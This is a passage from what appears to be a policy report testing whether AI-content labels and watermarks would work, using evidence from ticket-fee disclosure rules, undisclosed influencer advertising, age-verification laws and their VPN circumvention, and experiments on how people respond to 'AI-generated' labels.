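The argument requires buyers to notice that information is missing and to draw the right conclusion. Restaurant customers in Los Angeles apparently didn't do this when hygiene cards were optional. StubHub's customers had an easier inference to make, because they only had to assume that other sites charged similar fees. If they had assumed this, StubHub's full prices would not have looked expensive.

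Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson showed in 2006 how hidden charges can survive competition when some buyers overlook them. Hotel parking, an extra that guests can avoid, illustrates their theory. Hotels compete by cutting room rates and recover the money from guests who didn't think about parking before they arrived. Suppose one hotel charges honestly and advertises that its rivals don't. Guests who see the advertisement learn to book a rival's cheap room and park elsewhere. The honest hotel has paid to educate its rivals' customers without gaining any of them, so hotels have little reason to advertise this way.

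Buyers can avoid a parking charge, but they cannot avoid StubHub's fee, as Blake and colleagues point out. An informed buyer therefore gains nothing by choosing a site that hides its fee, so this part of the theory does not apply to tickets. The theory's starting point is still relevant. If enough buyers compare only the first price they see, the site with the lowest first price will win them, whatever it adds later.

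### Two sellers, with and without a rule

An example with invented numbers shows why a site loses sales if it alone includes its fee in the first price buyers see. Sites A and B offer equivalent seats at $100 plus a $15 fee. Of 100 buyers, 60 choose the lowest price they see first and pay whatever is added at checkout. The other 40 compare full prices, including fees. Buyers split evenly between the sites when the prices they compare are equal.

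| | First price at A | First price at B | Tickets sold by A | Tickets sold by B | A's fee income | B's fee income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both add the fee at checkout | $100 | $100 | 50 | 50 | $750 | $750 |
| Only A includes the fee | $115 | $100 | 20 | 80 | $300 | $1,200 |
| Both include the fee | $115 | $115 | 50 | 50 | $750 | $750 |

When only A includes the fee in its displayed price, it loses 30 of its 50 customers, although its tickets cost the same as B's. B has no reason to do the same, since its income would fall from $1,200 to $750. A can win back all the customers it lost only by eliminating its fee or by hiding it again, as StubHub did. A voluntary agreement to include the fee would be fragile because either site could gain $450 by breaking it, whereas a rule that binds both would remove that gain.

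The example assumes that the number of buyers stays fixed, but the StubHub experiment suggests that seeing full prices would lead some people not to buy at all. If 10 of the 100 decided that $115 was too much, each site would sell 45 tickets and earn $675. Both would lose income under the rule because fewer people bought tickets, not because buyers switched sites.

### The federal fee rule

StubHub came to favour a rule for all sellers, and when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, proposed one, the company wrote that federal action was necessary to bring in full pricing fairly across the industry. The rule took effect on 12 May 2025 and covers live-event tickets and short-term lodging. Sellers must show the total price wherever they show any price, and may initially leave out only taxes, shipping and optional extras. Penalties can reach $53,088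 per violation, according to FTC guidance.

Most of the large sites switched to showing full prices at the same time. Ticketmaster announced its switch on 12 May (Money, 2025), and the resale sites SeatGeek and Vivid Seats did so the same day, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram. A smaller competitor, TickPick, was already showing full prices.

StubHub missed the deadline for including fees in its advertised prices. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) alleges that the company had planned to phase in compliance over two days after the deadline, leaving National Football League tickets until last. The league was due to publish its schedule on 14 May, one of StubHub's busiest days of the year. That day, the site advertised a seat at a Dallas Cowboys game for $236 and added a $59 fee (25%) at checkout. The FTC sent a warning letter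 the same day, and StubHub had fixed its displays by the next day, according to *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2026).

For those few days StubHub was in the position its rivals had held in 2014. In an internal review from June 2025, which the FTC quotes, StubHub staff wrote that its figures had at first risen because competitors had switched to showing full prices and it had not. They also predicted that StubHub would generally lose sales and market share once it switched too, because "Lowest lead-in price wins." The early rise is probably the clearest evidence that StubHub's 2014 losses came at least partly from buyers moving to rivals, since it is the same effect in reverse and the company's own staff recorded it.

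In April 2026 StubHub agreed to pay $10 million to settle the case. It neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *StubHub to pay $10 million for failing to disclose full price* (2026), but said it strongly disagreed with the FTC's view. The FTC says the whole sum will go to refunds for people who bought tickets from 12 to 14 May. The refunds compensate those customers, but a company that expects to pay back only what it gained has little to lose by complying late.

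The evidence on market shares comes mostly from the companies. StubHub's *Letter to Stockholders* reports that the value of tickets sold through its sites grew by 6% in 2025, to $9.2 billion, and that it gained market share in North America. Stock Analysis' *StubHub Holdings Earnings Call Transcripts* records a 10% drag from full pricing in the third quarter. At Vivid Seats, resale orders fell from 3.1 million to 2.2 million in the second quarter, and the chief executive partly blamed the rule for unusually volatile sales, as Hypebot reported.

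This roughly matches the pattern in the example, where full prices reduce sales but no longer reduce StubHub's share of them. The match is only suggestive because Vivid Seats also cited economic uncertainty, StubHub was comparing 2025 with a year that included Taylor Swift's record-breaking Eras Tour, and neither company's figures isolate the effect of the rule.

There is even less evidence that the rule, which does not cap fees, lowered prices. More than a year after it took effect, Shearer (2026) estimated in *How to Save Audiences $11 Billion on Live Events* that brokers' mark-ups and excessive service charges were together adding over $11 billion a year to the cost of American events. This estimate does not show what fees would have been without the rule. Buyers may also still find it difficult to compare prices. In *StubHub ticket pricing raises questions about fairness and what concertgoers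 really pay*, Backman reports that NBC News asked nine volunteers to order the same StubHub ticket and they saw different prices.

### How far the comparison with AI marks holds

The FTC had few sellers to watch. In 2017 Ticketmaster handled an estimated 80% of first-time ticket sales and StubHub about half of resale, according to Skadden's *FTC Invites Comment on Online Ticket Sales, Examines GAO Report* (2018). Officials could check a seller's compliance by opening its website, and after a single letter StubHub changed its displays within a day. But sending a letter cannot add a watermark to an open-weight AI model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

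Ticket buyers also wanted the information. They left StubHub because other sites looked cheaper, then paid those sites' fees anyway. Once every site had to show its full price, hardly anyone had a reason to look for one that didn't. But a student who wants to hide AI use still has a reason to look for a chatbot that doesn't mark its output, even if all the others do.

In another respect, the ticket case probably exaggerates the risk. Including a 15% fee raises the price every shopper sees when comparing sites, whereas a watermark changes nothing ordinary users would notice. They would have to hear about the watermark and care about it before they left. Nearly 30% of ChatGPT users told OpenAI they would use it less if it watermarked text and a rival did not. Their answers may not predict their behaviour, since StubHub's customers said they wanted full prices, but many bought elsewhere once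 StubHub showed them.

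## Sponsored posts: a label that the poster must apply

Compliance is much harder to check for paid social media posts than for ticket sites, where anyone can look at the first price shown. Influencers must label posts that a brand has paid for, but the payment is private, and a paid post can look just like a sincere recommendation. The law therefore relies on posters to declare something that outsiders usually can't verify, as do rules that ask creators to declare their use of AI.

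### Hidden advertising on Twitter

In *How Much Influencer Marketing is Undisclosed?* (2025), Ershov, He and Seiler estimated that 96% of sponsored posts on Twitter had no disclosure. They collected posts from 2014 to 2021 that mentioned any of 268 brands with large followings. About 773,000 of these posts had a label such as #ad, and 100.7 million did not. The hard part was estimating how many of the unlabelled posts were advertisements.

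No collection of known hidden ads exists, so Ershov and colleagues trained software on labelled ads instead, assuming that brands want similar wording whether or not the influencer adds a label. To represent unpaid posts, they chose posts containing at least one of the 20 two-word phrases most common in unlabelled posts, such as "last night", and none of the 20 most common in ads, such as "available via". They then deleted those phrases so that the software had to learn from the rest of the wording.

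In a test on posts held back from the training, the software recognised 89.2% of the ads and wrongly flagged 8.2% of the unpaid posts. It then classified 24% of the remaining unlabelled posts as ads. Some of those were false alarms, and Ershov and colleagues used the known error rates to correct for them. If p is the true share of ads, then:

0.892p + 0.082(1 − p) = 0.24

This gives a p of just under 20%. When the unpaid training posts are included, hidden ads make up 18.8% of all unlabelled posts. That is about 19 million hidden ads, compared with 773,000 labelled ones.

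Ershov and colleagues designed a second version of the software to undercount hidden ads, and it still put the hidden share at 82%. That implies only about 3.5 million hidden ads, so their number is very uncertain, though their share of all ads is fairly stable. The software detects commercial language rather than payment, so it may count a post by an unpaid fan who passes on a discount code. But labelled ads would make up at least half of all ads only if fewer than 1% of the unlabelled posts were paid.

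Disclosure improved little over the eight years. The average brand left 98.4% of its sponsored posts unlabelled in 2014 and still left 94.4% unlabelled in 2021, although the FTC issued guidance in 2015, wrote to 90 influencers and marketers in 2017 and published clearer instructions in 2019. The agency learned of breaches mainly through complaints and had not fined any influencers. When it asked in December 2019 for labels to appear at the start of a post, only nine of the 268 brands made a sharp change. Those nine, which included Disney and Best Buy, also began labelling far more of their ads.

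### What official checks have found

Regulators in Europe have found higher compliance than this, but it was still low. In 2024 the European Commission and national authorities checked 576 influencers and found that 97% posted commercial content but only 20% consistently disclosed it, according to ICPEN's *Investigation of the Commission and consumer authorities*. Eunews reported that national authorities planned to contact 358 of them for further investigation.

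In the UK, the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), the advertising industry's regulator, took a random sample of 212 Instagram and TikTok accounts in 2024. Its *Influencer Ad Disclosure on Social Media* (2025) reports that 438 of the 769 ads it identified, or 57%, had adequate labels. This is higher than the Commission's 20% partly because the Commission counted influencers who label consistently, while the ASA counted individual ads. An influencer who labels nine ads out of ten would fail the Commission's test but add nine adequately labelled ads to the ASA's total.

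Compliance also varies by industry. The ASA's *Travel Influencer Disclosure* (2026) found adequate labels on only 20% of 276 travel ads from November 2025, and no attempt at disclosure on 69%. The ASA had picked travel because of the industry's poor record, so the result is weak evidence about influencers in general.

### Whether followers notice, and whether they mind

The ASA also commissioned an experiment on whether labels help people recognise ads, reported in *Consumer Awareness and Understanding of Influencer Marketing* (2025). In the experiment, 1,900 people aged 13 to 64 scrolled through a mock social media feed of ordinary brand advertisements, reviews and real influencer ads, and marked each post as "definitely", "maybe" or "not" an ad. The researchers edited eight influencer ads to carry different labels, or none, and showed each participant four of them. Since the rest of each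 post stayed the same, they could attribute differences in recognition to the label.

Across all versions, 54% of responses marked the influencer ads as definitely ads, compared with 74% for brand advertisements. More than a quarter of respondents did not recognise the influencer ads at all, according to the ASA's summary report, *Consumer Awareness and Understanding of Influencer Marketing* (2026). Labels raised recognition, most of all on posts that resembled ordinary content. "Paid Partnership", "Commission Paid" and "Ad" worked best, while "#gifted" and "#thanks" often did no better than no label. Followers probably notice labels less often than the respondents did, because nobody has asked them to look for ads.

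The experiment measured whether participants recognised advertising, not whether it changed what they bought. Four in five said they preferred influencers to be clear about advertising, but StubHub's customers had said much the same about full prices. *The Effects of Advertising Disclosure Regulations on Social Media* (Ershov and Mitchell, 2021) cites a field experiment on behaviour, in which Sahni and Nair varied whether restaurant ads carried a disclosure. Consumers responded more to the ads with a disclosure, perhaps because they took a restaurant's willingness to pay for advertising as a good sign. An influencer's ad may work differently, since much of its value to the brand comes from looking like a friend's advice.

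Studies of real influencer posts differ on whether labels reduce engagement. In Ershov and Mitchell's German data, labelled ads received roughly half as many likes as unpaid posts, while hidden ads received nearly as many as unpaid posts. But Bertaglia, Goanta and colleagues (2024), in *Influencer Self-Disclosure Practices on Instagram*, concluded that proper disclosure did not necessarily reduce engagement much. An industry study of Instagram found more likes and comments on posts tagged #ad than on commercial posts without a disclosure hashtag, according to MediaCat's *Study: Disclosure doesn't damage social media ads*. The influencer trade body and marketing data firm that published the study had an interest in that result.

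None of these comparisons isolates the label's effect, because influencers decide which posts to label. Li (2026), in *Signaling in Paid Product Placements*, found that streamers on Twitch, a live video site, choose strategically when to disclose prominently. Labelling will look harmless if influencers label the ads that followers will like anyway, and harmful if they label only the most blatant ones. Compliance depends on what influencers and brands expect from a label, and many of them evidently see little to gain.

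### How a rule can help those who break it

If labels reduce the attention a post gets, influencers who comply are at a disadvantage to those who leave their ads unlabelled and aren't caught. The rule may even help those who don't comply, because followers who know that ads need labels have more reason to trust a post without one. AI labels may also increase trust in unlabelled content, a side effect known as the implied authenticity effect.

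To see the size of the problem, suppose 60 of every 100 posts are sincere and 40 are paid, and followers know these proportions but can't tell which posts are paid.

| Share of paid posts with a label | Unlabelled posts | Hidden ads among them | Chance that an unlabelled post is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 40 | 60% |
| 50% | 80 | 20 | 75% |
| 90% | 64 | 4 | 94% |

As compliance rises, followers see fewer hidden ads but have more reason to believe each one they see, because they assume a paid post would be labelled. When 90% of paid posts have labels, a brand that hides an ad gets more trust than it could have had without any rule. Brands are therefore most tempted to cheat when almost all the others comply, so enforcement has to become more effective as compliance improves.

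Ershov and Mitchell's formal model adds the influencer's choice between sincere and paid posts. A stricter disclosure rule makes advertising less rewarding by putting labels on some paid posts, which then attract little engagement. But it also makes advertising more rewarding, because paid posts that escape the label gain trust relative to sincere ones. Either effect can be larger, so the rule can increase the total amount of advertising.

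### Germany's stricter rules

Ershov and Mitchell tested the model by comparing how German and Spanish influencers changed between 2014 and 2019. In October 2016, Germany's state media authorities announced that existing advertising law applied to social media, and that influencers had to label any post for which a brand had given them money or free products. Fines followed in 2017, including one of more than €10,000 for a fitness YouTuber. Spain made no such change, so its influencers served as the comparison group. The comparison used about 600 Instagram accounts in each country, selected from 12,000 to have similar subjects, starting years, posting rates and engagement.

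The rules clearly led to more labelling. Before the change, about 5% of posts had a disclosure, and the German share then rose by 9 percentage points relative to Spain. Sponsored content also increased, by 12% according to the published version, Ershov and Mitchell (2025). The software that identified this content was trained on German posts from 2018, so it might have recognised later German ads more easily. But there was also an increase when sponsored content was measured with a fixed list of commercial keywords, which needed no training.

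Unlabelled posts also became more likely to be ads, by about 2 percentage points on most of the measures. But there were fewer unlabelled posts, so followers may not have seen more hidden ads. Before the change, 95 of every 100 posts were unlabelled, and on one of the four classifiers 27% of those, or about 26 posts, looked like ads. Adding the estimated effects gives 29% of 86 afterwards, or about 25. Two other classifiers also give a roughly constant number, while the fourth gives an increase from about 13 to 16. Germany therefore gained many labelled ads, but on most of these measures it had about as many hidden ads as before.

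German posts gained less engagement than they would have if they had followed the Spanish trend. Ershov and Mitchell estimate the shortfall at 483 likes and 23 comments per post, compared with averages of 769 likes and 17 comments before the rules. The shortfall in comments can exceed the earlier average because engagement was growing over the period. Ershov and Mitchell suggest that followers disliked the extra advertising.

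The evidence that hidden ads gained trust is weaker. Ershov and Mitchell measured the ratio of likes for hidden ads to likes for unpaid posts in eight ways. The ratio rose in Germany every time, but only one of the eight increases was statistically significant at the 5% level. A separate analysis of individual posts found that likes for unpaid posts fell slightly while likes for hidden ads did not change. Hidden ads may have gained an advantage only because followers became warier of other posts.

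### Would stronger enforcement work?

Supporters of mandatory labels can reply that most countries have barely enforced them. Germany made both the influencer and the advertiser liable and fined some of them, and the share of labelled posts nearly tripled. Ershov and colleagues cite estimates that German influencers under these rules did not disclose 40% to 60% of their ads, compared with 88% in a sample of 100 American influencers on Instagram. The methods differ, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But Bertaglia and colleagues found similar rates of undisclosed ads in every country they studied except Germany, and in their data more labelled ads went with fewer undisclosed ones.

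British evidence points the same way. The ASA checked 122 Instagram accounts in 2021 and again in 2024, and the share of their ads with adequate labels rose from 35% to 49%. The ASA attributes part of the increase to its own monitoring and sanctions, but it also changed its methods between the two checks.

Registering influencers with a regulator does not seem to be enough to make them disclose their advertising properly. In *Across Platforms and Languages*, Gui, Bertaglia and colleagues (2024) examined 150 Dutch influencers on the media authority's public register and found that they still disclosed too little of it. Those with more followers were not necessarily more compliant, even though they are easier for a regulator to watch.

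Brands are a more promising target because one brand may pay many influencers and can make a label a condition of payment. Nine of the 268 brands moved their labels on Twitter, so such a change is possible, but it is rare when the risk of a fine is small.

Platforms can make labelling easier with built-in tools, and the ASA's experiment suggests that people understand a label such as "Paid Partnership". But a tool that influencers must switch on still depends on their honesty. In the European sweep, 38% of influencers did not use the platforms' labels, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin. Regulators are therefore turning to automated monitoring. The ASA's system collected more than 50,000 posts, videos and stories for its 2024 check, and RPC's *ASA & CAP 2025 Annual Report* predicts that the regulator will expect platforms to show they have controls that work at scale.

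Monitoring can raise the risk of getting caught because paid posts often leave clues. The ASA looks for personal discount codes, trackable links and earlier posts that reveal a relationship with the brand. An investigator who is still unsure can look for a contract or a payment. A creator who makes an AI picture at home may have no sponsor, contract or discount code, so if the file has lost its machine-readable mark, an investigator may have little evidence besides the creator's word.

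## Age checks on adult websites: displacement measured

The hygiene, ticket and influencer cases don't show how much activity a rule pushes beyond its reach. The best measurements of this come from American laws that make adult websites check their visitors' ages. Under these laws, visitors who can't or won't prove their age can't see the content, which is a far heavier burden than a label that only discloses information. The case is therefore poor evidence of how many people would bother to avoid an AI label, though it is good evidence of how people get around a rule they strongly dislike.

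### Two responses to the same laws

Louisiana's age-check law took effect on 1 January 2023, and 24 more states had similar laws in force by the end of 2025. Most of these laws cover sites where at least a third of the content is pornographic. The sites must verify that visitors are 18 or over, for example by checking a government ID, and in some states they can be fined thousands of dollars a day if they don't.

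*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) describes how the largest sites reacted to age-check laws. Pornhub, the most visited, blocked all visitors, including adults, in nearly every state with a law. The exceptions were Louisiana, where it checks ages, and Ohio, where it argues that the law doesn't apply to it. XVideos and XNXX, the next two largest, kept operating without checks. Pornhub's parent company, Aylo, is Canadian and the owner of the other two is Czech, so being foreign doesn't explain the difference. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pornhub had more to lose from bad publicity, while its less famous rivals counted on the difficulty of enforcing a state law abroad.

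People in the blocked states could go to another site, give up, or use a virtual private network (VPN). A VPN routes a connection through a computer elsewhere, so a Texan could appear to Pornhub to be in Chicago.

### Following the same devices past the block

Brown and colleagues used records from Comscore, a company that rewards people for installing software that logs their browsing. The records cover 554,866 adults' devices between 2022 and 2024. For each of 15 states, they followed devices from 16 weeks before the block until eight weeks after it, and compared them with devices in states without a block at the time. Time spent on Pornhub had followed similar trends in both groups before the block, so the researchers could attribute a later gap to it.

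Most traffic data locate people by their internet address, so VPN users aren't counted in the state where they live. Comscore instead assigns each device to the area where its owner registered, and its software logs a visit whether or not a VPN is on. It doesn't record VPN use, so Brown and colleagues inferred it from devices in blocked states that still spent time on Pornhub.

A good deal of that time continued. In the second month after a block, the average device spent 0.76 fewer minutes a week on Pornhub, down 54% from 1.40 minutes. (The averages are low because two-thirds of the devices never visited an adult site.)

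### Where the time went

To measure the whole effect, Brown and colleagues sorted the 25 most used adult sites into those that restricted access and those that did not. They then divided the time people had spent on them before the blocks by what happened to it afterwards. They use "cessation" for time no longer spent on any adult site.

| What happened to the time | Minutes per device per week | Share of all time on the 25 sites | Share of time on complying sites |
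|---|---|---|---|
| Already on non-complying sites (non-compliance) | 2.29 | 49% | – |
| Continued on complying sites (circumvention) | 1.41 | 30% | 59% |
| Moved to non-complying sites (substitution) | 0.49 | 10% | 21% |
| Left adult sites (cessation) | 0.49 | 10% | 21% |

Time on complying sites fell by 0.98 minutes, from 2.39 to 1.41. Non-complying sites gained 0.49 minutes, half of that loss, and the other half disappeared. Out of every 100 hours, the laws did not affect about 50, another 40 continued through circumvention or substitution, and 10 stopped. About 80% of the time originally spent on complying sites continued, there or elsewhere.

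The estimate for circumvention is probably too high, because it includes lawful visits to some complying sites that admitted anyone who passed an age check. Time on Pornhub fell from 1.40 minutes to 0.64. The other 0.77 minutes counted as circumvention were spent on the remaining complying sites, which kept 78% of their earlier time, a surprisingly large share if visitors needed a VPN to get in. Pornhub accounts for 59% of time on complying sites in Brown and colleagues' figures, but they call this the "vast majority" and therefore consider the lawful visits unimportant. They also classified sites partly by testing them in May 2026, well over a year after the browsing data end, so a few sites may not yet have had restrictions during the period studied.

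Continued time on Pornhub alone, where a check was possible only in Louisiana, accounts for about 14 of the 100 hours. The true figure for circumvention may well lie between 14 and 30 hours. If some sites did comply late, part of the difference belongs under non-compliance, which is already the largest category.

Almost all substitution was to XVideos and XNXX, and time on XVideos rose by about a third. Total time across all adult sites fell by 8%. Over these eight weeks, Brown and colleagues found no measurable shift to the more than 200,000 smaller adult sites that Comscore also tracks, although opponents of age checks often warn that they will drive people to obscure and less regulated sites.

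One likely reason is that two large, familiar sites were still open. Most of the large sites in Britain added checks in 2025, so data from there could show what happens when fewer such sites stay open. Biometric Update's *Is age verification killing porn site traffic?* cites an August 2025 *Washington Post* analysis, which found that 14 of the 90 most visited adult sites in the UK had no checks and that visits to them had surged. But the surge doesn't establish what share of users moved, and a site in the top 90 is not necessarily obscure.

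### Who is missing from the data

Comscore can't track browsing in private windows, which people may well use for adult sites. A private window doesn't hide the user's location, so it doesn't get around a block, but people who browse privately might respond differently from those who don't. The panel is also 87% desktop devices, while Pornhub reports that 92% of its American visits come from mobile devices.

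The most serious gap is that the panel includes no minors, the people the laws are meant to protect. Adults' use of VPNs to evade Pornhub's block is weak evidence of whether a 14-year-old would do the same. Brown and colleagues found mixed indirect evidence. People aged 18 to 24 cut their viewing less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs. But on desktop computers, viewing fell more in households with children than in those without, perhaps because some of the lost viewing was by children. Total time did not fall by more than 15% in any group they studied.

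Eight weeks may also have been too short for the split between the four categories to settle, since the fall in total time grew from 0.21 minutes a week in the first month to 0.50 in the second.

### Why search data cannot size the shift

Another study of the same laws, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026), found larger effects. It used Google Trends, which reports how popular a search term is in each state, to compare states that had introduced age checks with a statistical blend of states that had not. Over three months, searches for Pornhub fell by 51%, while searches for XVideos rose by 48% and searches for VPNs by 24%. The pattern held across many other reasonable choices of method.

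Google Trends scores each term from 0 to 100 relative to that term's own peak, so a point for Pornhub and a point for XVideos represent different numbers of searches. The 51% fall for Pornhub and the 48% rise for XVideos therefore don't show that nearly everyone who left Pornhub went to XVideos. In an earlier version of the paper, *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), Pornhub lost 440 points over three months and XVideos gained 362, or 82% as many. In the Comscore data, which measure minutes, XVideos gained only 42% of what Pornhub lost.

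VPNs distort the search figures too. When someone in Texas searches for Pornhub through a server in Chicago, Google Trends is likely to count the search in Illinois, so part of the 51% fall may come from people who never stopped visiting. Searches for VPNs don't reliably measure VPN use either, because a person may search once and use the service for years, or search out of curiosity and never install one.

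Searches and viewing can move in opposite directions. In the earlier version, searches for the word "porn" rose by 4.3%, while Brown and colleagues found that time on adult sites fell. People whose usual site has disappeared have to search for another. Search data are still a reasonable guide to which sites gained or lost. Lang and colleagues checked them against estimates of visits and found correlations of 0.84 for Pornhub and 0.81 for XVideos.

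### Why so many sites could ignore the law

Sites' non-compliance, which began before any users switched, accounted for about five times as many hours as substitution did. If XVideos and XNXX had obeyed the laws, the result would have been very different, though we can't tell by how much. Their users might have stopped, turned to VPNs or gone to the smaller sites, which gained very little while the big ones were open.

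Most adult sites, like XVideos, seem not to have complied. Georgia Tech's *Papers, Please*, which used an August 2025 crawl of a million popular websites, found age-check services on only 13.7% of self-described adult sites when connecting from Georgia and 14.8% when connecting from Texas. These figures are minimums, because the software looked for only 30 known services, could miss a check behind a login page, and would not count a site that blocked the state outright. Counting sites also overstates the problem, because the complying sites in the Comscore data included the largest one and accounted for about half of the time spent on the top 25.

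Sites have a clear motive not to comply, because they could lose users. Florida's complaint against the operators of XVideos and XNXX quoted a banner on the two sites predicting that with age checks they would "lose almost all our users", according to Floridian Press' *Florida Sues Czech-Owned Porn Sites For Not Blocking Child Access*. The operators had an interest in exaggerating, but StubHub had found going first costly even with a much lighter requirement. Florida had sent warning letters in April 2025, and the companies changed nothing, according to *Attorney General James Uthmeier Fights to Protect Children from Online Pornography* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2025).

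States have had mixed success against such companies. In June 2026 a federal judge in Kansas dismissed a case against the Spanish owner of SuperPorn.com for lack of jurisdiction, stressing that the Kansas user had neither bought a product nor paid for a subscription (McGrady, 2026, *Federal Court Dismisses NCOSE AV Lawsuit Filed in Kansas*). A week later, under a court order, Texas had Verisign, the registry that holds the web address Motherless.com, lock it until the site's owner posts a $9.14 million bond and introduces age checks for Texans (McGrady, 2026, *Texas AG 'Locks' Motherless.com Domain Over AV Non-Compliance*). The owner had ignored both the lawsuit and the judgment against it (FOX 7 Austin, 2026, *Texas court orders porn site to pay $9M bond*).

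European regulators may find it easier to enforce age checks on foreign sites, at least those based in the EU. The EU's top court ruled in June 2026 that France can require age checks from sites based in other member states, according to Reuters' *France can enforce porn site age checks, EU court says* (2026).

States have found it harder to act against circumvention than against non-compliance. Indiana sued Aylo after state investigators reached Pornhub through a VPN with a Chicago address. A judge dismissed the case in November 2026, finding that the law implied no duty to defeat VPNs, according to XBIZ's *Aylo Defeats Indiana Lawsuit Over VPN Use to Bypass Age Verification* (2026). Utah wrote such a duty into its law, but a federal court has blocked it as probably unconstitutional.

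### Would AI users do the same?

How many people leave a marked AI tool depends on how much the mark disadvantages them, how good the alternatives are, whether they know about the mark and which providers the law can reach. The 10 hours that moved, and the 40 that escaped the checks in total, therefore can't be taken as a forecast for AI marks.

Pornhub's users lost access to the product, whereas a mark hardly affects most AI users, so we should expect marks to cause much less displacement on average. But for people who pass off AI output as genuine, a mark may make the product as useless as a block would. They may behave more like Pornhub's users, whose total viewing fell by only about a fifth of the time they had spent on complying sites.

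XVideos was also an unusually good substitute because it was free, offered much the same material and needed no account. Switching between AI providers may be harder, although even a mediocre model can write a passable product review.

The block stopped Pornhub's users from reaching the site, so they had to respond immediately. A watermark doesn't force users to respond, so switching to unlabelled providers should be low at first, though it could rise quickly after a well-publicised case.

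Laws are easier to enforce against the big AI companies than they were against XVideos. Many of these companies sell subscriptions, which gives a court the local connection that was missing in Kansas, and most of the best-known have signed the EU's Code of Practice. The age-check laws left a large share of activity untouched, and that share is therefore likely to be smaller for AI, at least among commercial services. Marks may also spread beyond the places that require them. In the Georgia Tech crawl, more than 500 sites used age-check services for visitors from New York, which had no age-check law. An AI provider may likewise find it simpler to mark everything than to sort its users by country.

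A small foreign provider with no paying customers in the EU is more like the Spanish site, and a regulator would need some equivalent of Verisign to reach it.

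## How readers, viewers and buyers respond to AI labels

Researchers have studied AI labels through survey experiments and field data. In the experiments, paid participants answer questions about a post or message that is randomly shown with or without a label. They have only that item to think about, whereas someone scrolling through a feed may never look at the label. Field data record what people did on real platforms and in real shops, but creators there decide what to label, so labelled items may differ from unlabelled ones in other ways too. Most of the evidence on belief comes from surveys, while the field data mainly concern likes and sales.

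### What people notice and understand

People can miss a label even in a survey. In *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025), 7,579 Americans each saw one social media post, and some said they had not noticed the small banner under the image at first. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025), 2,870 British adults received a news article with either an agency photograph or a matching AI image, and remembered the picture's source poorly when asked afterwards.

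There is little evidence from real feeds. In *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, Sørensen reports Michael Wessel of Copenhagen Business School as saying that, on Meta's own figures, only around 0.006% of users engaged with AI labels. "Engaging" probably means tapping the label for more information, and people who read and understand a label don't need to tap it, so the share who notice labels must be higher. We can't tell whether it reaches even the third of English diners who noticed calorie counts. Platforms also leave many AI posts unlabelled. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) found platform labels on only 33% of the deepfakes they identified in high-risk subject areas.

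Those who do notice a label may misread it. A process label describes how somebody made the content ("AI-generated"), while a harm label warns that the content may deceive ("misleading"). An AI-generated picture can illustrate a true story, so a process label says nothing directly about truth. Yet in one of two experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, participants rated "AI-generated" as more helpful than "misleading" for judging whether a post was true. (In the other, they rated it less helpful than labels such as "false".)

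People also overestimate how much of the labelled content AI produced. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found that readers distrusted headlines labelled as AI-generated, even true or human-written ones, because they assumed that AI had produced the whole story. A vague label may be worse than a clear one or none. In *The paradox of AI content labeling* (2026), Gong, Peng and colleagues report two experiments with 760 people in which ambiguous AI labels made users more inclined to avoid the information. This supports the EU's choice of icons that distinguish "generated" from "modified", although "modified" could still mean either that someone brightened the sky or that they added a crowd.

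### Process labels and harm labels compared

Wittenberg and colleagues compared the two kinds of label using images that had circulated online and that fact-checkers or journalists had identified as AI-generated and misleading. In October 2023, they randomly assigned 3,223 people to see a post with one of four labels or no label. Participants first said how likely they were to share or like the post. After an unrelated task meant to draw their attention away from the label, they rated how much they believed the post's claim. A second experiment in December, with 4,356 people, included some labels that combined the two kinds of message.

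In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) tested labels in a setting closer to a real feed. In April 2025 they showed 877 Instagram users in Germany twelve posts each, six with authentic news photographs and six with AI images, and asked whether the event in each picture had happened. One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI images carried a label.

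The table shows the change in belief in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. A change of −0.14 would move someone from the middle of the unlabelled group to about its 44th percentile, and a change of −0.34 would move them to about its 37th.

| Study | Wording of the label | Kind of label | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wittenberg and colleagues, first experiment | AI-generated | Process | −0.14 |
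| | Manipulated | Mostly harm | −0.27 |
| | False | Harm | −0.23 |
| Wittenberg and colleagues, second experiment | AI-generated and could mislead | Both | −0.34 |
| | Edited or altered and could mislead | Both | −0.28 |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | AI-generated | Process | −0.27 |
| | Misleading (smaller text mentions AI) | Both | −0.28 |

Every label lowered belief. In the American data, labels that hinted at deception lowered it somewhat more than a plain "AI-generated" label, though the difference was statistically significant only for "manipulated". Labels with both messages had the largest effects, but neither message strengthened the other's effect.

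The German experiment compared a process label with a combined process and harm label, because the smaller text under the "misleading" label also said that AI had generated the media. The added warning had no measurable effect, but this doesn't establish that wording makes no difference, since the experiment didn't test a harm label alone.

The label "AI-generated" had nearly twice the effect in Germany as in the first American experiment. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest possible reasons including the country, the later date and the mixture of real and AI images. Older research makes the mixture a plausible explanation. Jakesch and colleagues presented identical human-written Airbnb profiles as the work of either a person or an AI, and the AI attribution reduced trust only when people believed they were seeing a mixture of the two, according to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure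 Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026). Real feeds also mix human and AI content, which is a reason to give the German figure more weight. But the German sample was highly educated and had a mean age of 31, so it can't show how older users would respond.

The two kinds of label differed more clearly in their effect on what people said they would do. In the first American experiment, "AI-generated" had no detectable effect on willingness to share a post (−0.04 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.08), while the other three labels all reduced willingness to share and like posts. In the second experiment, all the labels had smaller effects on engagement, and "AI-generated" again had no clear effect. Participants did find the process label much more useful than "misleading" for understanding how the image was made.

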